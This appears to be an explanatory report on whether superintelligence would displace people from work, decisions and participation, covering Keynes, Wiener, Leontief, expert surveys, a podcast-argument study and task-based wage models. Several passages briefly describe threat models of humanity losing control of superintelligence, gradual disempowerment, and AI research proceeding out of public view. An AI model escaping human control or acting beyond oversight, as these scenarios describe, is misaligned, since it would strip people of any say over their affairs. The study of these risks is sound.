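# Concerns That Superintelligence Would Replace People and Shut Them Out of Human Activities

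## What replacement and exclusion mean

The replacement argument about superintelligence is that machines more capable than people would take over people's work and decisions, and would shut people out of some activities. Employers, governments and customers would choose the machines because they do things better or more cheaply. The machines would not have to be hostile, unlike in the better-known fear that an AI system will escape control and attack people. Economists have debated a version of this argument since English textile workers smashed the knitting machines that threatened their living two centuries ago. Engineers and philosophers joined the debate after the Second World War.

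The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. It is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people, though definitions vary. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) define AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, and they complain that the literature often treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. The difference between "most" and "any" matters here because people may be able to earn a living from the tasks AI can't do. Both terms describe only ability, not what a system costs to run, whether the law lets it act, or whether anybody wants it to, so the arrival of either would not by itself mean that anyone had lost a job.

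In this report, a task is one piece of work, such as reading an X-ray. A job is a paid bundle of tasks, and a role is any recognised function, paid or not, such as judge, parent or citizen. Displacement means that AI does what a person did, and the person loses the task, the job or the decision. Exclusion means that a person who wants to take part in an activity cannot, or can take part but has no effect on it.

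### Work, decisions and taking part

A hypothetical doctor works on a general hospital ward. Software begins to read her patients' scans, write their discharge letters and watch their monitors overnight. Some years later, the hospital changes its rules so that the software's choice of treatment overrides hers when the two differ. Later still, the regulator forbids her to treat anyone without the software.

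The concern that superintelligence would replace people and exclude them from human activities contains three claims: that AI would take people's work, that it would take their decisions, and that people could no longer take part in an activity. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose the ward once needed twelve doctors and now needs four. Those four read every treatment plan, change the ones they disagree with and are responsible for the results. The eight who left keep their licences and can work at a nearby clinic that doesn't use AI. AI now does much of the ward's work, but doctors still make the decisions and medicine is still open to anyone qualified.

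If the hospital instead keeps all twelve doctors on full pay but gives the software the final say, they still examine patients, operate and talk to families, but they can no longer act on their own judgement when it differs from the software's. Much the same could happen without a rule. If the software is usually right, and overruling it means an hour of paperwork and the risk of a lawsuit, a doctor may have the final say for years and never use it.

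In the third case, the software only checks doctors' work. Doctors keep all their tasks and have the final say, but the law forbids treatment until the software has reviewed the case. A doctor who distrusts the software can no longer practise without it. She is shut out of an activity that was open to her, although AI has taken over neither her work nor her decisions. The rule may well be good for patients. Medical licensing also shuts people out, and few object to it, so anyone who objects to an exclusion still has to explain what is wrong with it.

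Whether someone has only lost decisions or has been excluded from an activity depends on how narrowly the activity is defined. A doctor whom software can overrule still takes part in treating patients, but she no longer takes part in choosing treatments, except perhaps by adding an opinion to a file nobody reads. Anyone who claims that AI will exclude people therefore needs to specify the activity.

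Each claim also needs different evidence. Employment and pay are relevant to the first claim, and how often people overrule the machine, and what happens when they do, is relevant to the second. Evidence about exclusion would come from laws, insurance terms, prices and customers' behaviour. A fall in the number of hospital doctors, for example, would be weak evidence of who makes the decisions on the wards.

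### Relative and absolute loss

People's losses can be relative, meaning they grow richer but matter less, or absolute, meaning they cannot meet their basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them to workers. AI then raises output to 1,000, and total pay doubles to 120. If the number of workers stays the same, each can buy twice as much as before, but the labour share (the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital) has fallen from 60 per cent to 12. This is a relative loss. If total pay instead falls to 20, the loss is absolute. People who live on wages alone have a third of what they used to have, and some of them may go hungry even though the economy is ten times as rich. Output grows by the same amount in both cases, so to tell which one people are in, we would have to know what they earn and what else they live on, such as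 savings, shares or a state pension.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes drew a related distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He wrote that we feel absolute needs whatever our neighbours have, but feel relative needs only because satisfying them lifts us above other people. He thought absolute needs might soon be met and relative needs perhaps never. On that view, a merely relative loss seems bearable because it hurts only our pride.

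Some writers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and state as these stop depending on them. These writers think that a loss of standing relative to others can turn into an absolute loss. For example, a doctor with a large income whom nobody consults has lost standing, but she has also lost the ability to change what the hospital does, and she may one day need that ability to protect her income.

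### From Keynes to Bostrom

Keynes's essay, written during the slump, popularised the phrase "technological unemployment", by which he meant unemployment that arises because we find ways of economising on labour faster than we find new uses for it. He called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in the advancing countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, with a good deal of leisure. Keynes was confident that new uses for labour would eventually catch up, but his definition doesn't guarantee that they will.

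Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), was much less confident. An industrial corporation had asked him for advice on automatic control. He could see how a small, cheap computer would take readings from photocells and thermometers, turn the shafts of the machinery, and correct itself using sensors on those shafts. He refused the work and instead, in a 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, warned of replacement "on the level not of energy, but of judgment".

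Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* makes the economic argument that an automatic machine is the exact equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. White-collar workers would get no special protection. Wiener limited his argument to low-level judgements, and he did not expect to see such machines in the corner grocery or garage, where the business was too small to afford them or the work so varied that almost every job would need a new program. He guessed that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established.

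The British statistician I. J. Good dropped the exceptions in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He welcomed this prospect, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's incorrect forecast that someone would, more likely than not, build one within the twentieth century.

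Good wrote about invention and did not address wages. The economist Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate known for tracing how a change in one industry affects the others, pressed the point about wages. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) uses the example of the telephone exchange. Around 1950, several thousand operators handled a million long-distance calls. Ten years later it took several hundred, and by 1979 a few dozen. Output per operator soared, and would become infinite when the last one left. Productivity figures are therefore a poor guide to how a profession is faring, since output per doctor would also rise on a ward that was cutting its doctors' jobs.

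He then compared workers with horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the American population of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph spread. The railway was on balance a complement to the horse, meaning that it raised demand for horses' work, because freight had to be hauled to and from the station. The internal combustion engine was a substitute, meaning that it lowered that demand, and the population fell. An observer in 1900 relying on sixty years of excellent data would have wrongly expected the growth to continue.

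Leontief developed the comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. He argued that workers could keep their jobs by accepting less pay, but only for a while, just as feeding horses less oats could have delayed their replacement by tractors. Tractors keep improving, while a horse's rations can be cut only so far, and human wages can be cut only within narrow limits. Displacement could therefore become an absolute loss if the wage at which an employer would still prefer a person to a machine falls below what the person needs to live.

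Leontief himself noted the main ways people differ from horses. They can reason, and in a democracy they can vote. He joked that if horses could have voted, Congress might have put all 20 million of them out to pasture. Votes might likewise protect people from absolute loss but still leave them with nothing to do that anyone needs. Leontief's remedy was shorter working hours combined with income from outside the labour market.

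The later authors moved the argument from wages to decisions. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. It quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but felt he could not dismiss his reasoning. Kaczynski argued that people might never hand power to machines on purpose, but could drift into such dependence that they had no practical choice except to accept the machines' decisions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the point to humanity as a whole. The fate of gorillas now depends more on what humans do than on what gorillas do, and humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

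### Why economists expected the jobs to come back

For a long time, these concerns did not persuade most economists. When a machine makes cloth cheaper, customers spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to make. Displaced workers move to other jobs, perhaps after retraining and a few bad years. Part of the gain also went into free time. By Leontief's figures, the American manufacturing week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to about 42 in the mid-1940s, and he worried because it had barely changed since. The overall record strongly supported the economists' view. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the machinery the Luddites attacked later lifted most of humanity above subsistence for the first time.

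Some economists dissented, but they did not shift the consensus. Leontief says John Stuart Mill changed his mind on the subject, though the more famous convert is David Ricardo, who in 1821 added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that machinery could hurt workers. Four years after Leontief's chapter appeared, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a National Academy of Sciences panel had called technology the solution to unemployment. The panel believed American factories were losing jobs partly because they adopted new machines too slowly and so fell behind foreign competitors.

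Acemoglu and Restrepo give the modern form of the explanation in *The race between machines and humans*. Automation takes old tasks away from people, but the economy keeps creating new and more complex ones in which people have the advantage over machines, whereas horses had no such tasks to move into. This is their answer to Leontief's 1952 prediction that labour would become less and less important and that new industries could not employ everyone who wanted a job.

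That early date is awkward for him. The Conversable Economist (2016), an economics blog, quotes him arguing in 1982 that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because machines were now taking over the functions of the human nervous system, whereas earlier machines had replaced muscle. By then he had been forecasting the decline of labour for thirty years, and Wiener's ten to twenty years had also passed. Many able people have already claimed that this time is different.

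Still, those failures tell us more about timing than about the argument itself. The economists' explanation requires a supply of tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines, and the machines of 1952 and 1982 left plenty. Go back to the doctor. When software took over her scans, she could move to work that hadn't existed before, such as checking the software or explaining its advice to frightened families. Suppose the software can do that new work too, from the first day and for less money. New tasks would keep appearing, but there would be no particular reason for a person to get them, and retraining would only prepare her for another job that the machine already does. (Formal models of wages disagree about how far pay would then fall.)

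Leontief did not go that far. His argument covered workers who follow specific instructions, and he thought creative imagination was the one human faculty that machines seemed unable to replace. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence removes that exception, as well as Wiener's exception for the corner garage. But it does not settle whether a machine would cost less than a person, or rule out patients who would pay to hear bad news from a person.

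## How opinion divides and which areas are named most often

People disagree about AI on more than whether the economy would still have work for them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the other points of disagreement by analysing all but two of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman talks with AI researchers, executives, economists and writers for two or three hours at a time.

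### How podcast guests argue

Language models summarised each guest's statements about AI's risks and effects, then split the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. A premise could be a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Where a guest had left out a step the argument needed, the models supplied it. Two models did each stage of the analysis independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final choice. This produced 1,943 conclusions, which the models sorted by topic and labelled optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

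The researchers then looked for contradictions on three topics: employment, human extinction and human relationships. The models paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and tested whether one person could hold both. If not, the models searched for the premises that clashed. They also checked whether each clash would disappear if the two speakers settled a different clash. A clash that would remain counts as a root disagreement.

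Of the 120 conclusions about employment, 66 were optimistic, 36 pessimistic and 18 neutral. They formed 2,358 opposed pairs, but the two conclusions contradicted each other in only 869 (37 per cent) of them. For extinction, 82 per cent of opposed pairs were contradictory.

The arguments about jobs suggest why it was so low. Seventeen speakers made the optimists' most common argument, that AI takes over routine tasks and people move up to work that needs creativity or judgement. Four speakers on the pessimistic side argued that AI will displace routine office jobs and simple service jobs first, while work that needs dexterity or original ideas will last longer. The two forecasts are almost the same. A programmer who now directs software instead of writing it may have good reason to welcome the change, while a clerk who has nothing left to direct may have good reason not to.

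Other optimists said that new jobs had replaced lost ones in the past (eight speakers), that ageing societies are short of workers (five), or that many of the threatened jobs are dangerous or dull (five). Five trusted retraining and policy to help people through the change. On the other side, six speakers expected the gains to go to a few, and five expected change to come faster than schools and governments could adapt. Four thought that losing a job takes away identity and purpose that no income can fully restore.

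Fewer speakers made the pessimistic argument in its strongest form. Four expected machines to match or beat people in one occupation after another until human labour became obsolete, and two argued that AI can be applied so much more widely than earlier machines that it will destroy more jobs than it creates. These arguments come closest to Leontief's comparison with horses. The optimists' favourite argument doesn't answer them because it depends on machines leaving people something to do, as does the economists' reply to Leontief.

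An optimist may still expect many people to lose their jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, counts as an optimist although he told Fridman that AI would eliminate many jobs. Ray Dalio, the founder of a large hedge fund, counts as a pessimist although he thinks automation is beneficial on average. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether the labour market will recover without deliberate policy. They also differ in their values, since Dalio thinks that harm to many people calls for an emergency plan even when the average person gains.

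Most of the other disputes over employment had less to do with values. Forecasts made up 19 per cent of the premises in the contradictory pairs but 48 per cent of the root disagreements. Claims about causes also made up a larger share of the root disagreements (38 per cent) than of the premises (29 per cent). The share for present facts was lower among the root disagreements, at under 8 per cent compared with 34, as was the share for value judgements, at 7 per cent compared with 16. The increase for forecasts is more certain than the one for causes, which could be as small as half a percentage point given the statistical uncertainty.

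If people disagree mainly about what will happen, later evidence should settle some of the disagreement. On Lex Fridman's podcast, the economist Paul Krugman said that robots were not taking all our jobs. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, expected job displacement to be modest for five years and then rise rapidly. Both spoke in the podcast's early years, so researchers can already begin to check Lee's forecast against employment data.

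The argument about companionship may be harder to settle. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes an AI friend, cited measurements showing that most conversations made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute them. He holds that human company is preferable, and more data on loneliness would not oblige him to change his mind. Across all the pairs on relationships, values and definitions caused more of the clashes than their share of the premises would predict, but with only 65 opposed conclusions, the difference could be chance.

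All this comes from one podcast, whose host picks the guests. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, and that conclusions grew more pessimistic after the release of ChatGPT. The balance of 66 to 36 therefore depends partly on whom Fridman invited and when, and it doesn't measure what clerks or lorry drivers think.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but that check did not cover the later step of deciding which conclusions contradict each other. At that step, all three models gave the same answer for only 76 per cent of the employment pairs, so the count of 869 contradictions might have been noticeably higher or lower with other models.

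### Three doctrines

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses published statements to sort experts into three doctrines by how much change they expect AI to bring.

The dominance doctrine holds that the first country or company to build superintelligence could easily disarm all its rivals and then keep its lead for good. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of superintelligence, which will probably wipe them out or leave them permanently without power. The milder replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over some or most of people's tasks, but that separate states and the economy will survive, and people will still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

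Believers in dominance and believers in extinction largely agree that superintelligence is possible and may come soon, but they disagree about whether its operators could control it. Most people in the replacement camp expect slower progress, and many think AGI needs scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict.

Amadori and colleagues use the label "replacement" for something narrower than the fear of being replaced. They class gradual disempowerment under extinction, although it is the most complete form of replacement. The dominance doctrine also involves a form of exclusion. A group that controlled a superintelligence could ignore elections and courts, so the votes of even the winning country's citizens might stop mattering.

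Within the replacement doctrine, opinions about jobs range from a smooth transition to almost complete unemployment. Some expect workers to learn AI-assisted versions of their present jobs. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects prices to collapse and demand for new products to explode, creating new kinds of work. He has also speculated that venture capital might be the only occupation left. According to Amadori and colleagues, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, both think that demand for human labour will disappear. Yet both are optimistic about what would follow. They have written essays that look forward to a richer world with faster science, and they call for new measures to share the wealth.

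Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, a campaign group, and two for Conjecture, an AI company in London. Neither organization is neutral in this debate, which may have influenced the paper's categories, since two of the three doctrines concern superintelligence that transforms the world and the third has to cover almost everyone else. The paper acknowledges that many experts straddle the doctrines. It is useful as a list of positions, but it doesn't show how common each one is because it doesn't count the experts who hold it.

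### What AI researchers expect

Surveys give a better idea of how common a view is. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the results of the group's fourth survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts asked the researchers about the same future in two ways and got very different answers.

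The typical respondent saw an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date for an even chance of full automation was 2098.

This gap of 56 years is odd, because if an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that beats people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the wording explain part of it. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of a nurse or a judge, and of things that a list of tasks leaves out, such as trust or responsibility. Or perhaps people answer questions about the distant future inconsistently, in which case neither date deserves much weight.

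Both dates have moved closer. The date for tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date for occupations was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which describes the third survey. Both questions are only about what machines could do, so even a correct answer would not predict whether machines will displace people.

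Respondents to the third survey gave AI at least an even chance of being able, by 2028, to build a payment website, produce a song that could pass for a popular musician's, and fine-tune a language model (adapt an existing model with further training). They expected mathematics to take much longer. VentureBeat reported that they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These forecasts reflect what researchers believed in 2023 and don't show what AI can do in mathematics now.

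Respondents to the fourth survey gave an average chance of 18 per cent, and a median of 10 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question combines the two outcomes, so the answers don't show how many researchers expect people to survive but lose control of their affairs.

AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, but only about a tenth replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 answers. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in those conferences and journals. The answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published.

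### Which areas people name

Some warnings don't name a specific area. In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Coda Story reported that more than 53,000 people signed it in a week, including Nobel laureates, senior politicians and members of the British royal family. The concerns it lists include "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", loss of freedom and possible extinction. Because it lists several concerns, we can't tell from a signature which ones motivated the signer.

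Bostrom was just as general when he told Coda Story that he expected a state in which "human labor is not needed for anything". He said people might still have a part as consumers, as a fully automated Disneyland would still need children to enjoy it. If he is right, a list of threatened occupations has little use in the long run, because every occupation is threatened. A list could still be useful before then, or if AI turns out to be much better at some kinds of work than at others.

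Guests on Fridman's podcast worried more about concentrated power than about jobs. Koçak and colleagues labelled each conclusion with up to three topics and recorded the attitude towards each one. The concentration of corporate and state power came up 138 times, and 73 per cent of those mentions were pessimistic. Employment came up 120 times, and 30 per cent of mentions were pessimistic. Dependence on AI, including lost skills and autonomy, came up 115 times, and 46 per cent of mentions were pessimistic. Guests talked far more about human identity, meaning and purpose (396 mentions), but they were more often hopeful than pessimistic about them.

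Office work is the usual example among paid jobs. Lee named data entry, back-office work and customer service. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey published in March 2026, in which economists ranked occupations by how they expected employment to change by 2030. Clerical workers ranked near the bottom, along with assemblers and machine operators.

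Another approach is to measure exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI improves in sudden jumps on a few kinds of task or steadily on many at once. It took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance from experienced workers. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at roughly 60 per cent of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, rising to more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. The paper found mostly steady improvement across many kinds of task.

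That makes it harder to single out one office occupation, because clerks, analysts and lawyers all work with text. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most such tasks by 2030. But they chose tasks that a language model could attempt, and their forecast is for work of minimally sufficient quality. Exposure also does not measure job losses, because a lawyer whose drafts AI can write to that standard still has clients to meet and may still have to correct the drafts.

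In software and science, the people closest to the work often worry about something other than their jobs. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress out of public view, in which case outsiders would lose any say over the research and might not even know about it. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that progress would become explosive.

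In medicine, the same change can inspire hope or fear. One of Fridman's guests looked forward to doctors becoming partners of AI systems instead of the only decision-makers, because more patients would then get good care. A doctor who wants to keep the final say might see that as a loss. Pessimistic guests raised a concern about work when they mentioned surgery as a field where machines could come to outperform people.

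For government and the armed forces, the main worry is that people will no longer make the decisions. Amadori and colleagues describe how organisations could hand more and more authority to AI because they fear falling behind less hesitant rivals. The pressure is greatest in war, where a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. Each side might prefer to keep people in charge but not dare to unless the other side did the same.

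Finance also appears on lists of exposed areas, though not because AI might replace its workers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the dangers of AI. Out of 14 sectors, the experts rated information and national security as the most exposed, with finance and insurance close behind. Their concerns about finance were fraud, security flaws and system failures, so the rating is not evidence about replacement. The experts did name unemployment, together with inequality, as one of five risks that would have a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 even after cost-effective countermeasures.

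Law comes up much less often. Amadori and colleagues discuss courts mainly because forged video could make evidence unreliable, and on the podcast legal responsibility for AI accounted for only 13 of 3,215 topic labels. This doesn't mean lawyers' jobs are safe, since much of their work is text.

Companionship gets much more attention than art. One podcast guest argued that AI would push the cost of making images and video towards zero and so disrupt the creative industries. Five guests thought that some people would come to prefer AI to human partners. This could exclude people who still want a human partner, since they need to find someone who wants one too. Other guests welcomed AI companions, and six speakers said that they could help people who are already lonely.

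The table shows where the concerns lie, but how often people name an area does not show how high the risk is there. Podcast guests answer the questions their host asks, and surveys cover the tasks their designers thought of. Text is also easy to give to a language model, so evidence about office work accumulates faster than evidence about nursing.

| Area | Who names it | The worry |
|---|---|---|
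| Office work | Lee, in Koçak and colleagues; economists, in InvestmentNews | Lost work |
| Software | Podcast guests, in Koçak and colleagues; AI researchers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who gave dates for tasks | Lost work |
| Science and mathematics | AI researchers, in Field and colleagues, about AI research | Lost decisions, and exclusion if research goes on behind closed doors |
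| Medicine | Podcast guests, in Koçak and colleagues | Lost work in surgery; lost decisions about treatment |
| Law | Amadori and colleagues | Forged evidence, which is not a form of replacement |
| Government | Amadori and colleagues | Lost decisions, and exclusion of citizens from power |
| The military | Amadori and colleagues | Lost decisions |
| Finance | Experts, in IDM | Fraud and system failures, which are not forms of replacement |
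| Art | A podcast guest, in Koçak and colleagues | Lost work |
| Care and companionship | Podcast guests, in Koçak and colleagues; Amadori and colleagues | Exclusion, if other people come to prefer AI company |

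## The pessimistic case about work

Leontief's comparison with horses doesn't specify how much of the work machines must take over before pay falls. Economists now study that question by dividing production into tasks. In their models, the economy needs many different tasks done, and AI takes over a growing share of them while people do the rest. Wages then depend on how much the remaining tasks are worth and how many workers compete to do them.

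### Ten tasks

Suppose a product sells for $200 and needs ten tasks, each of which takes an hour. If one worker does all ten, her employer can pay her up to $20 an hour. AI then becomes able to do nine of the tasks for $1 each. The worker now spends only one hour on each product, and the machine time costs $9, which leaves up to $191 for her hour. Her pay can rise more than ninefold even though AI does nine-tenths of her former work, because the remaining task is a bottleneck task, meaning one that the rest of the work needs and that AI cannot yet do.

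The worker may not get the full $191. It used to take ten workers to make ten products in ten hours, and now it takes one. Unless customers want ten times as many products, some of the other nine will be looking for work. They can all do the tenth task too, so competition for it will push down what it pays. Economists call this the displacement effect, because more people crowd into fewer tasks. It works against the productivity effect, which raises pay because each remaining hour of human work produces more.

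Now AI becomes able to do the tenth task, also for $1. An employer who cares only about cost will pay a person at most $1 for that hour, so the cost of the machine caps her pay. Her pay could fall from $191 to $1, although this last step automated only one task in ten. Anyone who had watched the first nine steps would have had good evidence that automation raises wages, much like the observer in 1900 who counted horses.

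### When labour stops being scarce

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) extend this reasoning to a whole economy. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs. On that scale, adding up a spreadsheet is simple and walking over rough ground is complex, regardless of which one people find harder. In their model, machines can do any task below a threshold of complexity, only people can do the tasks above it, and the threshold rises over time.

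While labour is scarce, the wage in their model is

w = [(1 − Φ) × Y/L]^(1/σ)

Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and Y/L is output per worker. The number σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. (This version sets general productivity at 1.) Automation raises one term in the brackets, output per worker, and lowers the other, the share of tasks left to people (1 − Φ). Wages go up at first because the rise in output outweighs the shrinking share of tasks, but they fall later when the shrinking share has the larger effect.

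Labour stays scarce as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, including machines, and L is the amount of labour. Past that point there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone. Some people go back to tasks that machines also do, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Wages climb until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, start to plunge at about 83 per cent, and have fallen by some 85 per cent by the time machines can do ten tasks in eleven, so the collapse comes before full automation. Pay falls to the return on capital, which is well above zero and, in this example, exactly what pay would have been without automation. Workers therefore lose all of a large gain, while the owners of capital keep theirs. Output is eleven times as high as it would have been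 without automation, and labour's share of it has fallen to an eleventh.

That example holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, the profits from automation pay for more machines, and more machines make the remaining human work scarcer and better paid. Whether wages rise or fall then depends on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate the race four ways:

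- Business as usual: human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, and machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining ones each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages grow roughly in step.
- Baseline AGI: human tasks do have an upper limit, and machines reach it in 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the machines get there.
- Aggressive AGI: machines reach the limit in five years, and wages collapse after about three.
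- A bout of automation: machines take over many tasks quickly but leave a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

Korinek and Suh took the 20 years and the five years, which are inputs to their simulations, from a guess about AGI that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so the simulations are not evidence of when or whether wages will collapse.

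The collapse in the two AGI scenarios follows from the assumption that there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. The argument for a limit is that a brain is finite, so it can do only a finite amount of computing. That seems right, but people can keep a task for reasons other than its complexity. A society might decide that only a human may be a judge or a priest, and Korinek and Suh accept that enough such jobs could keep wages growing.

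Even without the upper limit, wages keep rising only if machines take over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, given the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations. When they add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

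If AI also speeds up research by automating it, however, general productivity rises and raises wages, even after they have collapsed. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter, but they do not combine them in one model, so their work doesn't settle what happens to pay in the long run.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the economy keeps creating new tasks for people. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old, very small tasks. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. If machines can already do each of those things, the new job doesn't protect anyone from being replaced. This reply works only if a job is nothing more than the tasks that make it up. The AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys may doubt that, since they expected machines to master every task decades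 before every occupation.

Some workers can also fare much worse than the average. In a version of the model where people differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more while everyone else's pay falls to the return on capital. A government could prevent the general collapse in wages by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start doing so after 14 years, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

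### Pay and the price of computing

Workers can lose even when a machine makes the economy richer, because they don't have perfect insurance against new technology. Anton Korinek had examined this problem earlier with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics. Their conference slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017), start from an ideal world in which everyone has such insurance. In that world, any invention that lets the economy produce more makes everybody better off, including the workers it replaces.

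Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, identify two main ways the gains from an invention can go to other people. Innovators collect a surplus from it, and it changes what labour and capital earn. In the ten-task example, the seller of the machine may make a large profit, but the worker's hour loses its value whether or not the seller does.

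In a 2018 version of the slides, Korinek and Stiglitz label the two camps by how much they expect of the technology, so the "techno-optimists" have the gloomier view of jobs. The "techno-pessimists" think AI is one more wave of automation, which will replace some jobs, create others and leave nothing to worry about in the long run. The "techno-optimists" think AGI will make human labour redundant.

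The economist Pascual Restrepo replaces capital in general with computing. In Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, AGI makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. The slides for Restrepo's talk give a simple equation for each kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

The total amount of work done equals the hours people work plus the hours of human work that computing reproduces. As computing expands, the wage for an hour of work approaches what the computing needed to reproduce that hour could earn in its best other use. If the computing that could replace an hour of bookkeeping would earn $4 elsewhere, and the computing that could replace an hour of surgery would earn $300, the bookkeeper's pay approaches $4 an hour and the surgeon's approaches $300, however long either of them trained.

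Restrepo also finds that labour's share of national income approaches zero. This share can shrink without a cut in anyone's pay if the income from computing grows fast enough, and Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than they were before AGI. The falling share is therefore a relative loss, though the result about wages still allows absolute losses for particular people, such as the bookkeeper.

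Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks computing may be too valuable to use for much of what people do today, because it could be used for fusion energy or asteroid defence instead. On this account, many people would keep their jobs because growth no longer depended on their work.

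*Discussion*, a response to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), describes his predictions as being about a world with AGI and abundant computing. Until computing is abundant, a machine may be able to do a job and still cost more than the person who does it now. For example, a machine that costs $400 an hour would not hold down the wage of a worker who earns $30 an hour.

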